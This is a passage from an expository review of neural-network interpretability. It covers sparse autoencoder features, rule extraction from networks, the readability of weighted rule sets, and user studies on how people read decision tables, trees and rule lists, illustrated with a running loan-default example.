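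Most of the 1,024 features matched none of the concepts tested. Individual features also lacked much of the information in the 256 numbers. Researchers train a linear probe to predict a label from a weighted sum of all the activations. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.925 in identifying the events with the largest direction errors, but no single feature passed the tests for this.

The readable features also had little effect on the model's predictions of direction. Setting the clean feature to zero changed the average error by 0.03 degrees, while removing a feature that failed the tests for a specific meaning increased the error on clean events by 11 to 15 degrees. The clean feature became important only when Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained a second output to predict the size of the error. A reader could therefore know exactly when a feature is on and still be wrong to cite it as a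 reason for a prediction.

### Comparing features with human labels

An SAE feature is more convincing if it matches a concept that people defined before anyone looked at the feature. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) tested for such matches using two sets of photographs in which people had already marked concepts. One set was marked with 312 attributes of birds, such as a striped breast, and the other with 80 types of object in everyday scenes. The SAEs took embeddings from two existing image networks as input.

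For each concept, the researchers used the F1 score to find the feature that best matched the photographs showing it. They also tried joining up to three features with OR, and these groups did better than single features. Trained SAEs clearly did better than an untrained SAE or random activations, so training produced features that correspond to things people recognise. When groups could include up to 20 features, half of the bird attributes needed no more than five, though five units for one attribute is still far from one unit with one meaning. All the SAEs scored well below linear probes trained on the same embeddings.

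Features can also match a label for the wrong reason. Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of photographs that differed in one attribute or object, and checked whether the features matched to that attribute or object changed as expected. With one type of SAE on the bird photographs, adding features improved the match with the labels, but once the SAE passed a certain size, its features responded much less reliably to the edits.

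In one of their examples, the feature that best matched "sports ball" was strongly active on four tennis photographs, one of which had no visible ball. In another, the features matched to "orange upperparts" were strongly active on birds that were orange underneath. "Sports ball" and "orange upperparts" would be plausible names for these features, but "tennis" and "orange" would be more faithful.

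### Random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues asked how much of an SAE's apparent interpretability depends on learning the right features. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and compared them with versions whose learning they restricted. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point.

They scored 200 features from each SAE with a version of the automated interpretability score, using 50 excerpts that activated the feature and 50 that did not. The trained SAEs averaged 0.90 and the restricted ones 0.87. The results were also close on two other tests: finding a single feature that identifies a concept (0.72 against 0.69) and changing one fact in the model's output without changing others (0.72 against 0.73).

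The restricted version was only partly random. It could freely learn when each feature should be active, and its directions only had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points. That leaves a fair amount of room, since a direction at this limit can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a target at right angles to its start. Stricter baselines did worse. With the random weights that determine what activates each feature fixed, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

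A second experiment used artificial activations whose true features were known. Each activation was made by adding together about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with some directions occurring much more often than others. All four types of SAE reconstructed the activations fairly well, explaining 71% of the variance. But three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9%, while the others still found almost none. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found the features that generated the data.

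These results seem to conflict with those of Klotz and colleagues, whose trained SAEs clearly beat their baselines. The images, models and baselines all differ, and so does the timing. The descriptions behind the automated score are written after the SAE is trained, so they can be fitted to whatever it has learned, whereas the labels on the photographs already existed. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of SAEs. A high score may still mean that people can describe a feature, but it is weak evidence that the network itself represents what they describe.

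Even a feature with a good description may be inactive in some cases that the description covers. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to the examples that activate a feature, and checked whether the feature was active on them. Most features were active on most of the new texts. But of 1,347 features with an automated score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half. People who compared a sample of the failed texts with the original examples found 79% of them indistinguishable. One known cause is a second feature that covers part of the same topic. For example, a feature for mathematics may be inactive on algebra because algebra has its own feature. The mathematics feature would then mean "mathematics AND NOT algebra", but the examples that activate it would not show the exception.

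### Attaching rules to learned features

If SAE features are hard to describe in words, rules might describe them more precisely. XNNTab, the network by Elhadri and colleagues, tries this on tables of data such as the lender's. It has four training steps:

1. Train an ordinary deep network on the prediction task.
2. Train an SAE to rebuild the activations of the network's last hidden layer from a sparse code.
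3. Freeze both and retrain the output weights, W, on the SAE's reconstructions.
4. Merge the SAE's decoder, Mᵀ, with the output weights into a single matrix, W′ = WMᵀ.

The fourth step doesn't change the predictions, because two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one. It expresses each prediction as a weighted sum of SAE features, much as RuleFit's predictions are weighted sums of rules.

XNNTab then uses a rule-learning program to find rules that pick out the training cases that activate each feature most strongly. The program accepts only rules that match no other training cases, and XNNTab keeps the rule with the highest recall, meaning the one that covers the largest share of the strongly activating cases.

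The table compares the F1 scores of XNNTab with those of an ordinary deep network and a decision tree on all seven datasets. The last two columns give the average number of conditions per rule and of active features per prediction.

| Dataset | XNNTab | Deep network | Decision tree | Conditions per rule | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.787 | 2.2 | 28.7 |
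| Bank customers leaving | 0.752 | 0.751 | 0.735 | 1.8 | 33 |
| Credit | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.645 | 2.9 | 19 |
| Spam | 0.948 | 0.945 | 0.915 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Forest cover | 0.878 | 0.870 | 0.844 | 2.2 | 115 |
| Gestures | 0.634 | 0.632 | 0.448 | 2.8 | 32 |
| Cars | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.932 | 2.2 | 27 |

XNNTab matches the ordinary network and beats the decision tree on every dataset, by a wide margin on the gesture data. Its rules are short, but its features are not very sparse. On the census data, about 29 of the 64 features are active for a typical person.

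Elhadri and colleagues call the model "fully interpretable", but the recall of its rules makes this hard to accept. They publish 15 rules for the census data, with recall from 0.24 to 0.82. These are five of them:

| Feature | Rule | Strongly activating cases | Cases covered | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Not "other relative" AND capital gain > 26,532 | 226 | 185 | 0.82 |
| 40 | Not married AND education level < 13 AND capital gain ≤ 8,028 | 15,294 | 11,625 | 0.76 |
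| 9 | Not married AND age ≤ 37.5 AND education level < 12 | 11,968 | 7,271 | 0.61 |
| 5 | Age ≤ 20.5 AND weekly hours ≤ 24.5 | 1,758 | 754 | 0.43 |
| 63 | Female AND age ≤ 18.5 AND weekly hours ≤ 24.5 | 978 | 236 | 0.24 |

Of the 978 people who strongly activate feature 63, only 236 fit its rule, which seems to describe teenage girls and young women who work part-time. The rule doesn't show what the other 742 have in common. They might be young men, older students or several unrelated groups. An analyst who cited the rule to explain every strong activation would be wrong for about three people in four.

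The rule also leaves out how active the feature is. XNNTab multiplies the output weight by the feature's value, so a strong activation affects the output more than a weak one. The rule doesn't distinguish between strengths within the group of 978, and by design it doesn't cover the weaker activations that people outside the group can have.

Plain accuracy would hide most of this, as with other rare features, because the rule is correct for 97.7% of the roughly 31,700 people in the training data.

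The rule for feature 63 has the lowest recall of those published, but six of the 15 have a recall below 0.5. Elhadri and colleagues publish all five rules for spam, and the highest recall among them is 0.56. The rule-learning program also rejects any rule with a recall below 0.2, so features that are even harder to describe get no rule but still affect the predictions. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are incomplete and treat recall as a measure of their reliability.

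### Rules that define and rules that describe

A rule defines a unit if, for every possible input, the unit is on when the rule is true and off when it is false. XNNTab's rules are meant to meet only the first of these conditions.

*Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks* (Odense, 2019) counts an error whenever the rule and the unit disagree, whether the rule holds while the unit is inactive or the unit is active while the rule fails.

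Odense also uses M-of-N rules, which suit hidden units better than a plain AND. An M-of-N rule is true if at least M of its N conditions hold. It works like a weighted sum in which every condition has the same weight and M is the threshold, so it is a natural approximation to a unit that adds up many inputs. The drawback is that a short M-of-N rule can be equivalent to a very long formula. Writing it as an OR of ANDs takes a separate conjunction for every way to choose M conditions from N, which makes M × (N choose M) conditions in all.

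One of Odense's examples is a first-layer unit in a network that classifies pictures of clothing. The unit takes a weighted sum of a patch of 25 pixels. To make it comparable with a rule, Odense treats it as on when its value is at least 0.134. Increasing the penalty on complexity produced four rules:

| Rule | Agreement with the unit | Conditions when written as an OR of ANDs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 93.9% | 60 |
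| 2 of 4 | 92.3% | 12 |
| 2 of 3 | 90.0% | 6 |
| 1 of 1 | 67.0% | 1 |

Three pixel conditions predict the unit correctly nine times in ten. But using six conditions removes less than half of the remaining errors, and each condition is about a single pixel, which means little to a reader.

Units further inside a network are harder to describe. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to every layer of three networks that recognise handwritten digits, and often found no rule that was both simple and accurate for the inner units. A more thorough search would probably have helped little, since on small networks a slower method that guarantees the best rule list did only slightly better, with 93.4% agreement against 90.3% in one case.

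The final layer was much easier to describe with rules in two of the three networks. In those two, short rules that predict the network's answer from the hidden units below agreed with the network about 99% of the time. But a rule that always answered "no" would agree about 90% of the time, because each of the ten digits is the answer for only about a tenth of the images. The rules also don't explain what the hidden units mean, so learning that the network answers "seven" when two of units 14, 60 and 101 are high only helps someone who can already interpret those units.

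Chaining the rules together from the pixels up to the answer would compound their errors. If a rule depends on six units, each described correctly 94% of the time, and the errors are independent, all six descriptions are right only about 69% of the time. Odense and d'Avila Garcez avoided this by giving each layer's rules the network's true values for the layer below, so their figures apply to one layer at a time.

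Another option is to change the network so that rules fit it better. González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017), in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, started from DeepRED, which grows decision trees to predict each layer from the one below and combines their paths into rules. Such methods lose information when they reduce a unit's continuous values to on or off. González and colleagues therefore retrained networks to use fewer connections and to keep each unit close to its highest or lowest value. This made rules considerably easier to extract from networks that had learned known logical formulas. The retrained units were more rule-like, so the extracted rules left out less information about them.

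For a lender, whether a rule defines a unit or only describes it matters most when the rule is false for an applicant. In a model with rule-like units, a false rule adds nothing to the applicant's score, so a loan officer can ignore it. But in a model like XNNTab, the feature that the rule describes may still add its full weight.

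## Whether readable units add up to a readable model

Tic-tac-toe is a clean test of premise 3, that readable units make a readable model, because the correct rules are already known. The data set has 958 final boards. Each of the nine squares holds an X, an O or nothing, and the task is to predict whether X has won. Eight rules are enough, one for each row, column and diagonal. Each rule combines three conditions, as in "top left = X AND top middle = X AND top right = X".

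Perreault and colleagues trained two kinds of logical network on these boards. In their own Neural Logic Network, one active rule is enough to predict a win. The Rule-based Representation Learner instead adds up weighted rules in a linear output layer. Both scored 100% on boards left out of training. The Neural Logic Network found exactly the eight rules, while the Rule-based Representation Learner used 313.6 rules on average, with about two conditions each.

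A rule with two conditions is easier to read than one with three, so the larger network's individual units are slightly more readable. But nobody could learn the game from its 300 rules. Premise 3 is therefore false as a general claim, since both networks have readable units but only the smaller one is readable as a whole.

The larger network's rules included six of the eight winning lines, along with roughly 308 other rules. A third model, an optimal decision diagram (a decision tree whose branches can rejoin), had about 30 rules and scored 83.85%. None of its rules was a winning line. Like paths in a tree, its rules all include the root's test, even if the true rules don't need it.

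A model can also recover more of the true rules than another and still predict less accurately. In an artificial benchmark called Monk's second problem, a case is positive when exactly two of six variables have their first value. Writing this as conjunctions takes 15 rules of six conditions each. The Neural Logic Network recovered eight of them and scored an F1 of 79.22, whereas the Rule-based Representation Learner recovered none and scored 95.26. Perreault and colleagues report 24% excess rules for their network on this problem, but that figure only compares its total of 18.6 rules with the true 15. More than half of its rules were not among the 15.

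A perfect rule set can also differ from the one a reader expects. In an early test on tic-tac-toe, a Neural Logic Network learned the three rows and three columns, but in place of each diagonal it had the rule "no O on this diagonal". This rule is correct for finished games. Every winning line for O crosses both diagonals, so O cannot have won if one of them has no O. The game cannot be a draw either, because a draw fills the board and the diagonal would then be all X. X must therefore have won. A reader needs this argument about the whole game to see why such an easily read rule works.

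### How a weighted sum spreads out a rule

A linear output layer can combine two-condition rules into a three-condition rule. For example, three rules for the top row could each have a weight of 1: "left and middle are X", "middle and right are X", and "left and right are X". Three Xs switch on all three rules and score 3, while two Xs switch on only one and score 1. A cut-off of 2 therefore detects a row of three Xs, although no single unit represents the complete row.

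This stops working when the 24 pair rules for all eight lines are added into one sum. If X wins with the top row in three moves, the board scores 3, but the drawn board below scores 5 because X holds five pairs of squares that share a line.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| X | O | X |
| X | O | O |
| O | X | X |

To separate the two boards, the network needs more rules, perhaps with negative weights for squares that O holds. Each new rule also changes the scores of other boards, which may then need correcting. As a result, many units together represent a complete row. This is a distributed representation, even though each unit has an exact two-condition definition.

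Perreault and colleagues think that something like this happened in the Rule-based Representation Learner. They base this on the hundreds of very small rules it produced, many with a single condition. They did not trace how its weights combine to detect a row, and the networks differed in more than their output layers. The Rule-based Representation Learner started with 1,024 logical units for tic-tac-toe and the Neural Logic Network with 128, and only the Neural Logic Network went through their full procedure for deleting unnecessary weights.

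Their experiment on kidney disease suggests that pruning matters a lot. They merged five trained Rule-based Representation Learners, which had 175 rules between them, and removed rules that did not help. This left 62 rules, and a stricter round left 13 distinct ones that still classified all 400 patients correctly. (The five networks also had 2,663 rules with no conditions, which at most add a constant.) Most of the 13 have a single condition, such as "diabetes = yes" or "serum creatinine ≤ 1.27", and a weight for or against the disease. The result is readable, much like a doctor's scorecard, though it takes a small calculation for each patient. Since the pruning used the same 400 patients, the perfect score is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones.

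Even a very short weighted list leaves something out if the reader doesn't know how the rules combine. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Structured Declarative Rule Sets*, give an example with three rules and a default:

| Weight | Rule |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | a AND b → x |
| 0.9 | b AND c → y |
| 0.7 | c AND d → x |
| – | otherwise → z |

When a, b, c and d are all true, all three rules apply. The answer is y if the heaviest rule decides, but under weighted voting x wins by 1.5 to 0.9. Fürnkranz and colleagues write out both procedures in pure logic, with an intermediate unit for each rule. Letting the heaviest rule decide takes seven rules, and weighted voting takes nine. Five of those nine only specify which combinations of the original three rules lead to x and which to y. The weights on the original three rules contain the same logic, but readers can't see it directly.

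### Fewer rules or fewer conditions

The table gives the results for all eight data sets. Perreault and colleagues report the average number of rules and the average number of conditions per rule. Multiplying the two gives the approximate total number of conditions.

| Data set | Neural Logic Network: F1 | Rules | Total conditions | Rule-based Representation Learner: F1 | Rules | Total conditions |
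|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100 | 8.0 | 24 | 100 | 313.6 | 633 |
| Chess endgame | 99.31 | 9.2 | 51 | 99.47 | 461.8 | 716 |
| Monk's second problem | 79.22 | 18.6 | 105 | 95.26 | 101.0 | 209 |
| Kidney disease | 98.08 | 6.8 | 17 | 98.91 | 35.0 | 37 |
| Wine | 94.44 | 29.4 | 163 | 95.58 | 38.6 | 42 |
| Adult (census records) | 65.38 | 69.2 | 1,559 | 80.31 | 2,855.2 | 11,478 |
| Balance, numerical inputs | 57.54 | 94.2 | 1,144 | 73.86 | 691.6 | 1,805 |
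| Balance, categorical inputs | 53.75 | 71.8 | 364 | 78.84 | 169.2 | 213 |

The Neural Logic Network has fewer rules than the Rule-based Representation Learner in every comparison, but not always fewer conditions. On wine and on one version of the balance data, the Rule-based Representation Learner's many rules are so short that they contain fewer conditions in total. On Adult, the Neural Logic Network's 69 rules average 22.5 conditions each, so the Rule-based Representation Learner has 41 times as many rules but only about seven times as many conditions, and few people would work through either model.

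The Adult models also differ in accuracy, though it is hard to tell by how much. The Rule-based Representation Learner's F1 score of 80.31 is ten points above the score for XGBoost, a boosted tree ensemble that is usually hard to beat on such data. In the XNNTab experiments, an ordinary decision tree scored 78.7 on the same census records. Some of these scores may be averages over both classes while others cover only one class, which would exaggerate the gap.

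In the balance dataset, a pair of scales tips towards the side with the greater weight times distance. This relationship is easy to understand, but a network of ANDs and ORs can express it only by listing the 625 possible cases. A weighted sum represents numerical comparisons more naturally, and Perreault and colleagues cite this as the reason the Rule-based Representation Learner did better. Removing the output layer makes a model easier to read only if a modest number of rules can describe the problem.

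### Rules that overlap

A weighted rule set can be hard to follow even if it isn't especially long. Krishnamoorthy looked for three sources of difficulty in RuleFit, FIGS and SIRUS. FIGS grows several small trees at once and adds their outputs, and SIRUS keeps the rules that recur most often in a random forest. The analysis covers one training split for each of five data sets.

**Opposite signs.** To classify crabs, RuleFit produced these two rules, among others:

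| Rule | Weight |
|---|---|
| index ≤ 23.5 AND frontal lobe ≤ 17.3 AND body depth ≤ 11.45 | −1.23 |
| index ≤ 26.0 AND frontal lobe ≤ 17.75 AND body depth ≤ 11.3 | +0.17 |

Each rule covers 38 crabs in the training data, and 36 crabs are covered by both. Together the two rules lower the score of those 36 by 1.06, though a reader who saw only the second rule would think that being small raises a crab's score. FIGS produced a similar pair on a hepatitis data set. One leaf added 0.192 for 87 patients with low bilirubin and albumin, and a leaf in another tree subtracted 0.022 for the same 87 and four more.

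**Nested thresholds.** Seven of the RuleFit rules for crabs use only the index and the frontal lobe, and they form ten pairs in which one rule lies inside the other. For example, "index ≤ 23.5 AND frontal lobe ≤ 17.1" has a weight of −0.87 and lies inside "index ≤ 24.5 AND frontal lobe ≤ 18.05", which has a weight of −0.11. Whenever the first rule applies, the second does too, so their combined effect is −0.98 before counting the other five rules. The weights of the near-duplicate rules in the Boston housing model add up in the same way.

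A single prediction can depend on many rules at once. Depending on the data set, RuleFit had between 6.7 and 19.2 active rules per new case on average, and 35 were active for one crab. FIGS has one active leaf per tree, which gave between 1 and 18 active leaves per prediction. SIRUS used only ten rules, of which two to four were true of a typical case, but a SIRUS rule also contributes a value when it is false, so a reader has to consider all ten for every prediction.

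Krishnamoorthy chose these examples while proposing a rival method, so they show that the patterns occur but not how common they are. The conflict between the crab rules is also mild, since the positive weight is about a seventh the size of the negative one. The overlap may even have been useful, since RuleFit had an AUROC of 0.997 on the crab data, the highest of the six methods in the main comparison, while Krishnamoorthy's method had 0.974.

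To compare how much there is to check in different models, Krishnamoorthy defines three audit-load counts:

- *Model units* are the nonzero weights in the final model.
- *Model inspection units* are all the conditions a reviewer has to read to check the whole model, plus any terms that use a variable directly.
- *Instance inspection units* are the conditions consulted for one prediction, averaged over the test cases.

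If each of the four leaves in the lender's tree has its own weight, the tree has four model units. Each leaf is two tests deep, so there are eight model inspection units, but a single applicant takes only two tests. The last two counts can rank models quite differently, as the averages over 12 medical and biological data sets show:

| Method | AUROC | Conditions in the whole model | Conditions per prediction |
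|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthy's method | 0.830 | 72 | 30.0 |
| RuleFit | 0.831 | 78 | 78.1 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 0.853 | 13,597 | 28.7 |
| XGBoost | 0.838 | 1,773 | 279.2 |

RuleFit has almost the same figure in both columns because someone has to check every rule for every case. The Explainable Boosting Machine learns a curve for each variable, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of variables, and adds up the values. Of the models compared, it takes the most work to audit in full and the least to check for a single prediction.

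Its enormous total shows a weakness of the count, which includes every small step in a curve even though a person can take in a plotted curve at a glance. The count can also understate how hard a rule is to understand. One heart disease rule from Krishnamoorthy's method requires that resting blood pressure multiplied by the code for a scan result be greater than 315. This counts as one condition, but few doctors could say what it means. Krishnamoorthy acknowledges that the counts measure conditions, not mental effort.

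### Adding depth

A model can be much shorter when its rules can use the results of other rules. In *An Empirical Investigation into Deep and Shallow Rule Learning*, Beck and Fürnkranz (2021) illustrate this with parity, which here means checking whether an even number of inputs are true. Changing any one input changes the answer, so a rule that left out an input would cover both even and odd cases. With five inputs, each rule in a flat list has to mention all five, so it covers only one combination. Half of the 32 combinations have an even number of true inputs, so the list needs 16 rules with 80 conditions in total.

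A layered version needs only eight rules with two conditions each:

1. The last two inputs are even if both are true or both are false.
2. The last three are even if the third input is true and the last two are not even, or if the third is false and the last two are even.
3. The same pattern adds the second input, then the first.

Computing the parity of n inputs takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ flat rules but only 2(n − 1) layered ones. For 20 inputs, that is 524,288 flat rules compared with 38 layered ones.

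Less artificial formulas grow in the same way. Suppose the lender expects a default if

(savings < 1,000 OR income < 1,500) AND (missed payments > 2 OR past bankruptcy)

Written as an OR of ANDs, this becomes four rules, each with one condition from the first bracket and one from the second. In general, n brackets of two conditions become 2ⁿ rules of n conditions each, which explains the n × 2ⁿ growth that Wang and colleagues noted for their logical layers.

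A loan officer could call the lender's first bracket "short of money" and the second "poor record", and the rule "short of money AND poor record" would then be very easy to read. A trained network doesn't supply these names, so its rule would look something like "unit 12 AND unit 31", and the officer would have to look up both definitions.

An unnamed unit is still readable in one sense, because it has a short, exact definition and a person can compute its value by hand, but it may have no description in words. One of Beck and Fürnkranz's artificial targets takes nine rules and 24 conditions in flat form, and 12 conditions in layered form. Part of the layered version is "(b AND i) OR c OR j". If those letters stood for unrelated facts about an applicant, the officer could evaluate the unit correctly every time and still have no name for it.

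Even a unit with a clear name may not be informative by itself. In the parity example, one unit can be named "an even number of the last four inputs are true", but if the first input is true half the time, regardless of the others, knowing this unit's value alone doesn't help predict the final answer. Each rule in an ordinary flat rule set is at least evidence for some class, but an intermediate unit may matter only in combination with others, in which case a loan officer could not cite it alone as a reason for or against a loan.

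Layers also make the meaning of a rule depend on other parts of the model. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that if a later rule adds a new way to reach an intermediate conclusion, it changes every rule that uses that conclusion. If the lender added "rent > half of income" to the definition of "short of money", the rule "short of money AND poor record" would cover more people, even though its wording stayed the same. Perreault and colleagues limited their networks to one layer of ANDs and one of ORs partly for this reason. Units further from the inputs have less direct definitions, and it is much harder to see which cases switch them on.

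Deeper rule networks have so far been only slightly more accurate than shallow ones. Beck and Fürnkranz compared networks with five, three and one hidden layers on 20 artificial problems, each with ten true-or-false inputs. They generated the problems from random deep networks but made sure that 20 flat rules would be enough for each. The networks' average accuracies were 94.7%, 95.0% and 93.9%, respectively. Two standard methods did better than all three. Ripper, a flat-rule learner from 1995, reached 95.9%, and a decision-tree learner reached 96.4%.

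Beck and Fürnkranz deliberately used a simple training method, so their results are better evidence about depth than about the best possible rule network. On six real data sets, the five-layer network had the best average rank of the three networks. But on tic-tac-toe, the network with one hidden layer was the most accurate, at 95.4%, compared with 92.0% for three layers and 89.6% for five. Tic-tac-toe has little intermediate structure to exploit, because the rules just list the winning lines. Beck and Fürnkranz compared accuracy and did not examine whether the deeper networks were easier to read.

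### What it costs to reduce the reading

The quickest way to deal with hundreds of rules is to read the ones with the largest weights first, but small weights can add up. Suppose a loan officer reads only the lender's strongest rules and misses 30 others, each with a weight of 0.05, that are also on for an applicant. Together they add 1.5 to the total, almost as much as the lender's strongest rule, which has a weight of 1.6. Starting from −2.0, this raises the predicted probability of default from 12% to 38%. Deleting the minor rules removes the problem, as in the kidney model with 13 rules, but it creates a new model that needs its own test on new cases.

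Penalising size during training avoids some of this reading, but can reduce predictive performance, depending on the data. The decision diagrams in Perreault and colleagues' comparison were often tiny. On wine, 4.2 rules were enough for an F1 score of 95.87, higher than either logical network, and on kidney disease three rules scored 97.67. On tic-tac-toe, the diagram fell 16 points short of both networks. The choice of penalty also matters, because penalising the number of rules favours packing more conditions into each one, while penalising the number of conditions may spread them over more rules.

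Krishnamoorthy's remedy is to allow each variable in only one tree. The standard version still lets individual terms outside the trees share variables with each other, but a strict version bans that too. The strict version reduced the average number of conditions from 72 to 61 and the average AUROC by 1.8 percentage points. The trade-off varied across data sets. On the crab data, AUROC fell by 4.7 points while the number of conditions stayed at about 40. On the heart-disease data set with the blood-pressure rule, AUROC fell by 3.1 points and the number of conditions fell from 75 to 54.

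Sirocchi and Verda (2025), in *Enhancing interpretability of rule-based classifiers through feature graphs*, leave the rules as they are and draw a map of them. Each variable is a point, and a line between two points shows how strongly the variables work together across all the rules. Before a final rescaling, the strength of the line between variables i and j is

1 − Π (1 − pₖᵢ × pₖⱼ × qₖ), with the product over all rules k

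Here pₖᵢ measures how much rule k's error would increase without its conditions on variable i. The rule's usefulness, qₖ, is the share of its own class that it covers multiplied by the share of cases from other classes that it leaves out. One important rule is enough to produce a strong line between two variables, even if they appear together in no other rule.

Such a map can condense hundreds of rules into one picture, and separate maps for each class show which variables matter for which outcome. The maps omit the cut-off and direction of each condition. A loan officer could see that savings and missed payments jointly matter for defaults, but could not use the map to work out the prediction for a single applicant.

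## What experiments with people show

Premise 4 is that people perform better with models built from rule-like units. Researchers can test this by giving people a model, asking them questions with right answers, and recording their errors and response times. Several teams have done this with rules, but most compared one way of writing rules with another. Their results help in deciding how to present rules, but not whether to use them.

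### The same logic in different layouts

The lender could write the same logic as a decision tree, a rule list or a decision table, which gives each combination of answers its own column:

| Missed payments > 2? | Yes | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings < 1,000? | Yes | No | Either |
| Prediction | Default | Repay | Repay |

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables with binary trees, ordinary rules and oblique rules, whose conditions are weighted sums of several variables. Participants classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. With the tables, they were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident, and they also voted the tables easiest to use. All of them were business students who had never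 used any of the formats, as Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) point out in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*

Each column of a decision table is a conjunction, like a path in a tree, so the tables probably did best because of their layout. The oblique rules, which use weighted sums, were the closest thing in this experiment to embedding units. But the tables' advantage over the other three formats doesn't show how much harder a weighted sum is to use than an ordinary condition.

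Other experiments have ranked the formats differently. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) cites one in which trees were better than tables for following investment strategies, and another in which indented if-then-else text worked better than either when people had to find the conditions for a given action.

Their own experiment changed only the layout of the rules. It used 18 rules over eight variables, with at most three conditions per rule. There were four groups, with 303 people in total after exclusions. One group read the rules as ordinary text. For the other three, each variable had its own column, and the conditions appeared as text, small graphics or both. A typical question asked which prediction was most common among the rules that match a person with high calcium. Readers of the ordinary text took more than 40 seconds on average, and the groups with columns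 were 18 to 19 seconds faster. Accuracy was close to 100% in all four groups.

The task was easier than using a model like RuleFit, because participants only had to count the predictions of the matching rules rather than add up weights.

### Hidden exceptions in rule lists

Bastani and colleagues recruited 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning and showed them two explanations of a random forest that predicted diabetes. One was a decision tree with 31 nodes and the other was a much shorter rule list. Five questions covered tasks such as classifying a patient or choosing which patients a stop-smoking programme should target. The students answered more accurately with the tree despite its size (p = 0.02). One question about the list required noticing that only its first three lines matter for patients taking arthritis medication, and 65% answered it correctly, compared with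 91% for the corresponding question about the tree.

Rule lists are harder to read than they look because every "else" adds a hidden condition. Suppose the lender's list begins:

1. If missed payments > 2 AND savings < 1,000, predict default.
2. Else if income < 1,500, predict default.

The second line applies only to people who don't meet the first line's condition, so its full condition is "income < 1,500 AND NOT (missed payments > 2 AND savings < 1,000)". By the tenth line, a reader has to keep nine such exceptions in mind.

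The diabetes result comes from one tree and one list, and Bastani and colleagues had to adapt the answer options to each format. But a second test is consistent with the same explanation. The students also compared a 15-node tree with a decision set, a collection of rules without "else", for a program that balances a pole on a cart. This time, the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

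Wang (2017) found a similar pattern among undergraduates in *Multi-Value Rule Sets*. The method in the title lets one condition accept several values, as in "state = California or Texas", so that one rule can replace several. Seventy students in a machine-learning class took an online quiz, and 66 passed a screening question about rules. Each then used models from five methods to predict whether two credit-card customers would default. The models' own accuracy on new customers was nearly the same:

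| Method | Conditions | Variables | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-value rule set | 10 | 5 | 82% |
| Scalable Bayesian rule list | 15 | 10 | 82% |
| Bayesian rule set | 17 | 8 | 81% |
| Ripper | 23 | 12 | 82% |
| CBA | 35 | 6 | 80% |

Students made the fewest errors with the multi-value and Bayesian rule sets. They made the most with the rule list, even though it had fewer than half as many conditions as CBA's model, so the number of conditions did not predict errors across formats. Wang suspects that the list's "else-if" structure caused the errors. Size seems to have mattered more for speed, since students took less than half as long with the multi-value rule set as with Ripper or CBA.

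With only two predictions per student and method, small differences in accuracy mean little. Wang also developed the two methods with the fewest errors. Still, the result agrees with an earlier comparison that Yuan and colleagues describe, in which people were faster and more accurate with rule sets than with rule lists.

Each rule-like hidden unit has a complete definition, so it has no unstated exceptions. But models often combine these units in a weighted sum, and the students in Bastani's and Wang's experiments did not have to work with such a sum.

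### Where the answer is in the tree

Piltaver and colleagues studied which properties of a classification tree make it harder to use. They recruited 69 people, including students, data-mining researchers and other computer specialists, and 52 of them finished every task. The trees sorted animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles and had between 3 and 11 leaves.

| Task | Correct answers | Average time |
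|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Check a statement against the tree | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Find what would have to change for a different class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Find an unusual property within a class | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

The most important factor was how far down the tree a person had to read to answer the question. When people classified animals, greater depth significantly slowed them in 13 of 18 comparisons but did not make them less accurate. Extra leaves mattered less, and mainly for harder questions. This supports Lipton's distinction between the length of a path and the size of a tree. The size of a tree may matter little to a loan officer checking one applicant, but it will matter to an auditor who has to read the whole tree.

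Accuracy at classifying cases is also little evidence of how well people do harder tasks. When searching for unusual properties, data-mining experts were right 89% of the time and students 64%. A lender that tested its loan officers only on classification could conclude that they understood a model even if they would struggle to find a pattern in it.

People took longer and made more mistakes when they checked negated statements, and negation had a larger effect than adding depth, leaves or branches. This matters for units taken from tree paths, because every "no" branch adds a negated condition. A negated numeric condition can be restated positively, so "NOT missed payments > 2" becomes "missed payments ≤ 2", but a negated condition on a category, such as "not married", stays negative.

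The experiment covered only trees, all fairly small, and deliberately used a familiar subject. In a pilot study with rules about diabetes, however, Yuan and colleagues found that participants could guess the answers from what they already knew, with little need to read the rules. So for the main experiment, the researchers invented a disease and renamed the variables after minerals such as zinc and magnesium.

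### Why longer rules can be more convincing

Fürnkranz and colleagues call one model more *comprehensible* than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more *plausible* if people are more likely to accept it. They define the two properties separately because a rule can have either property without the other. For example, anyone can apply the rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days, but nobody would believe it.

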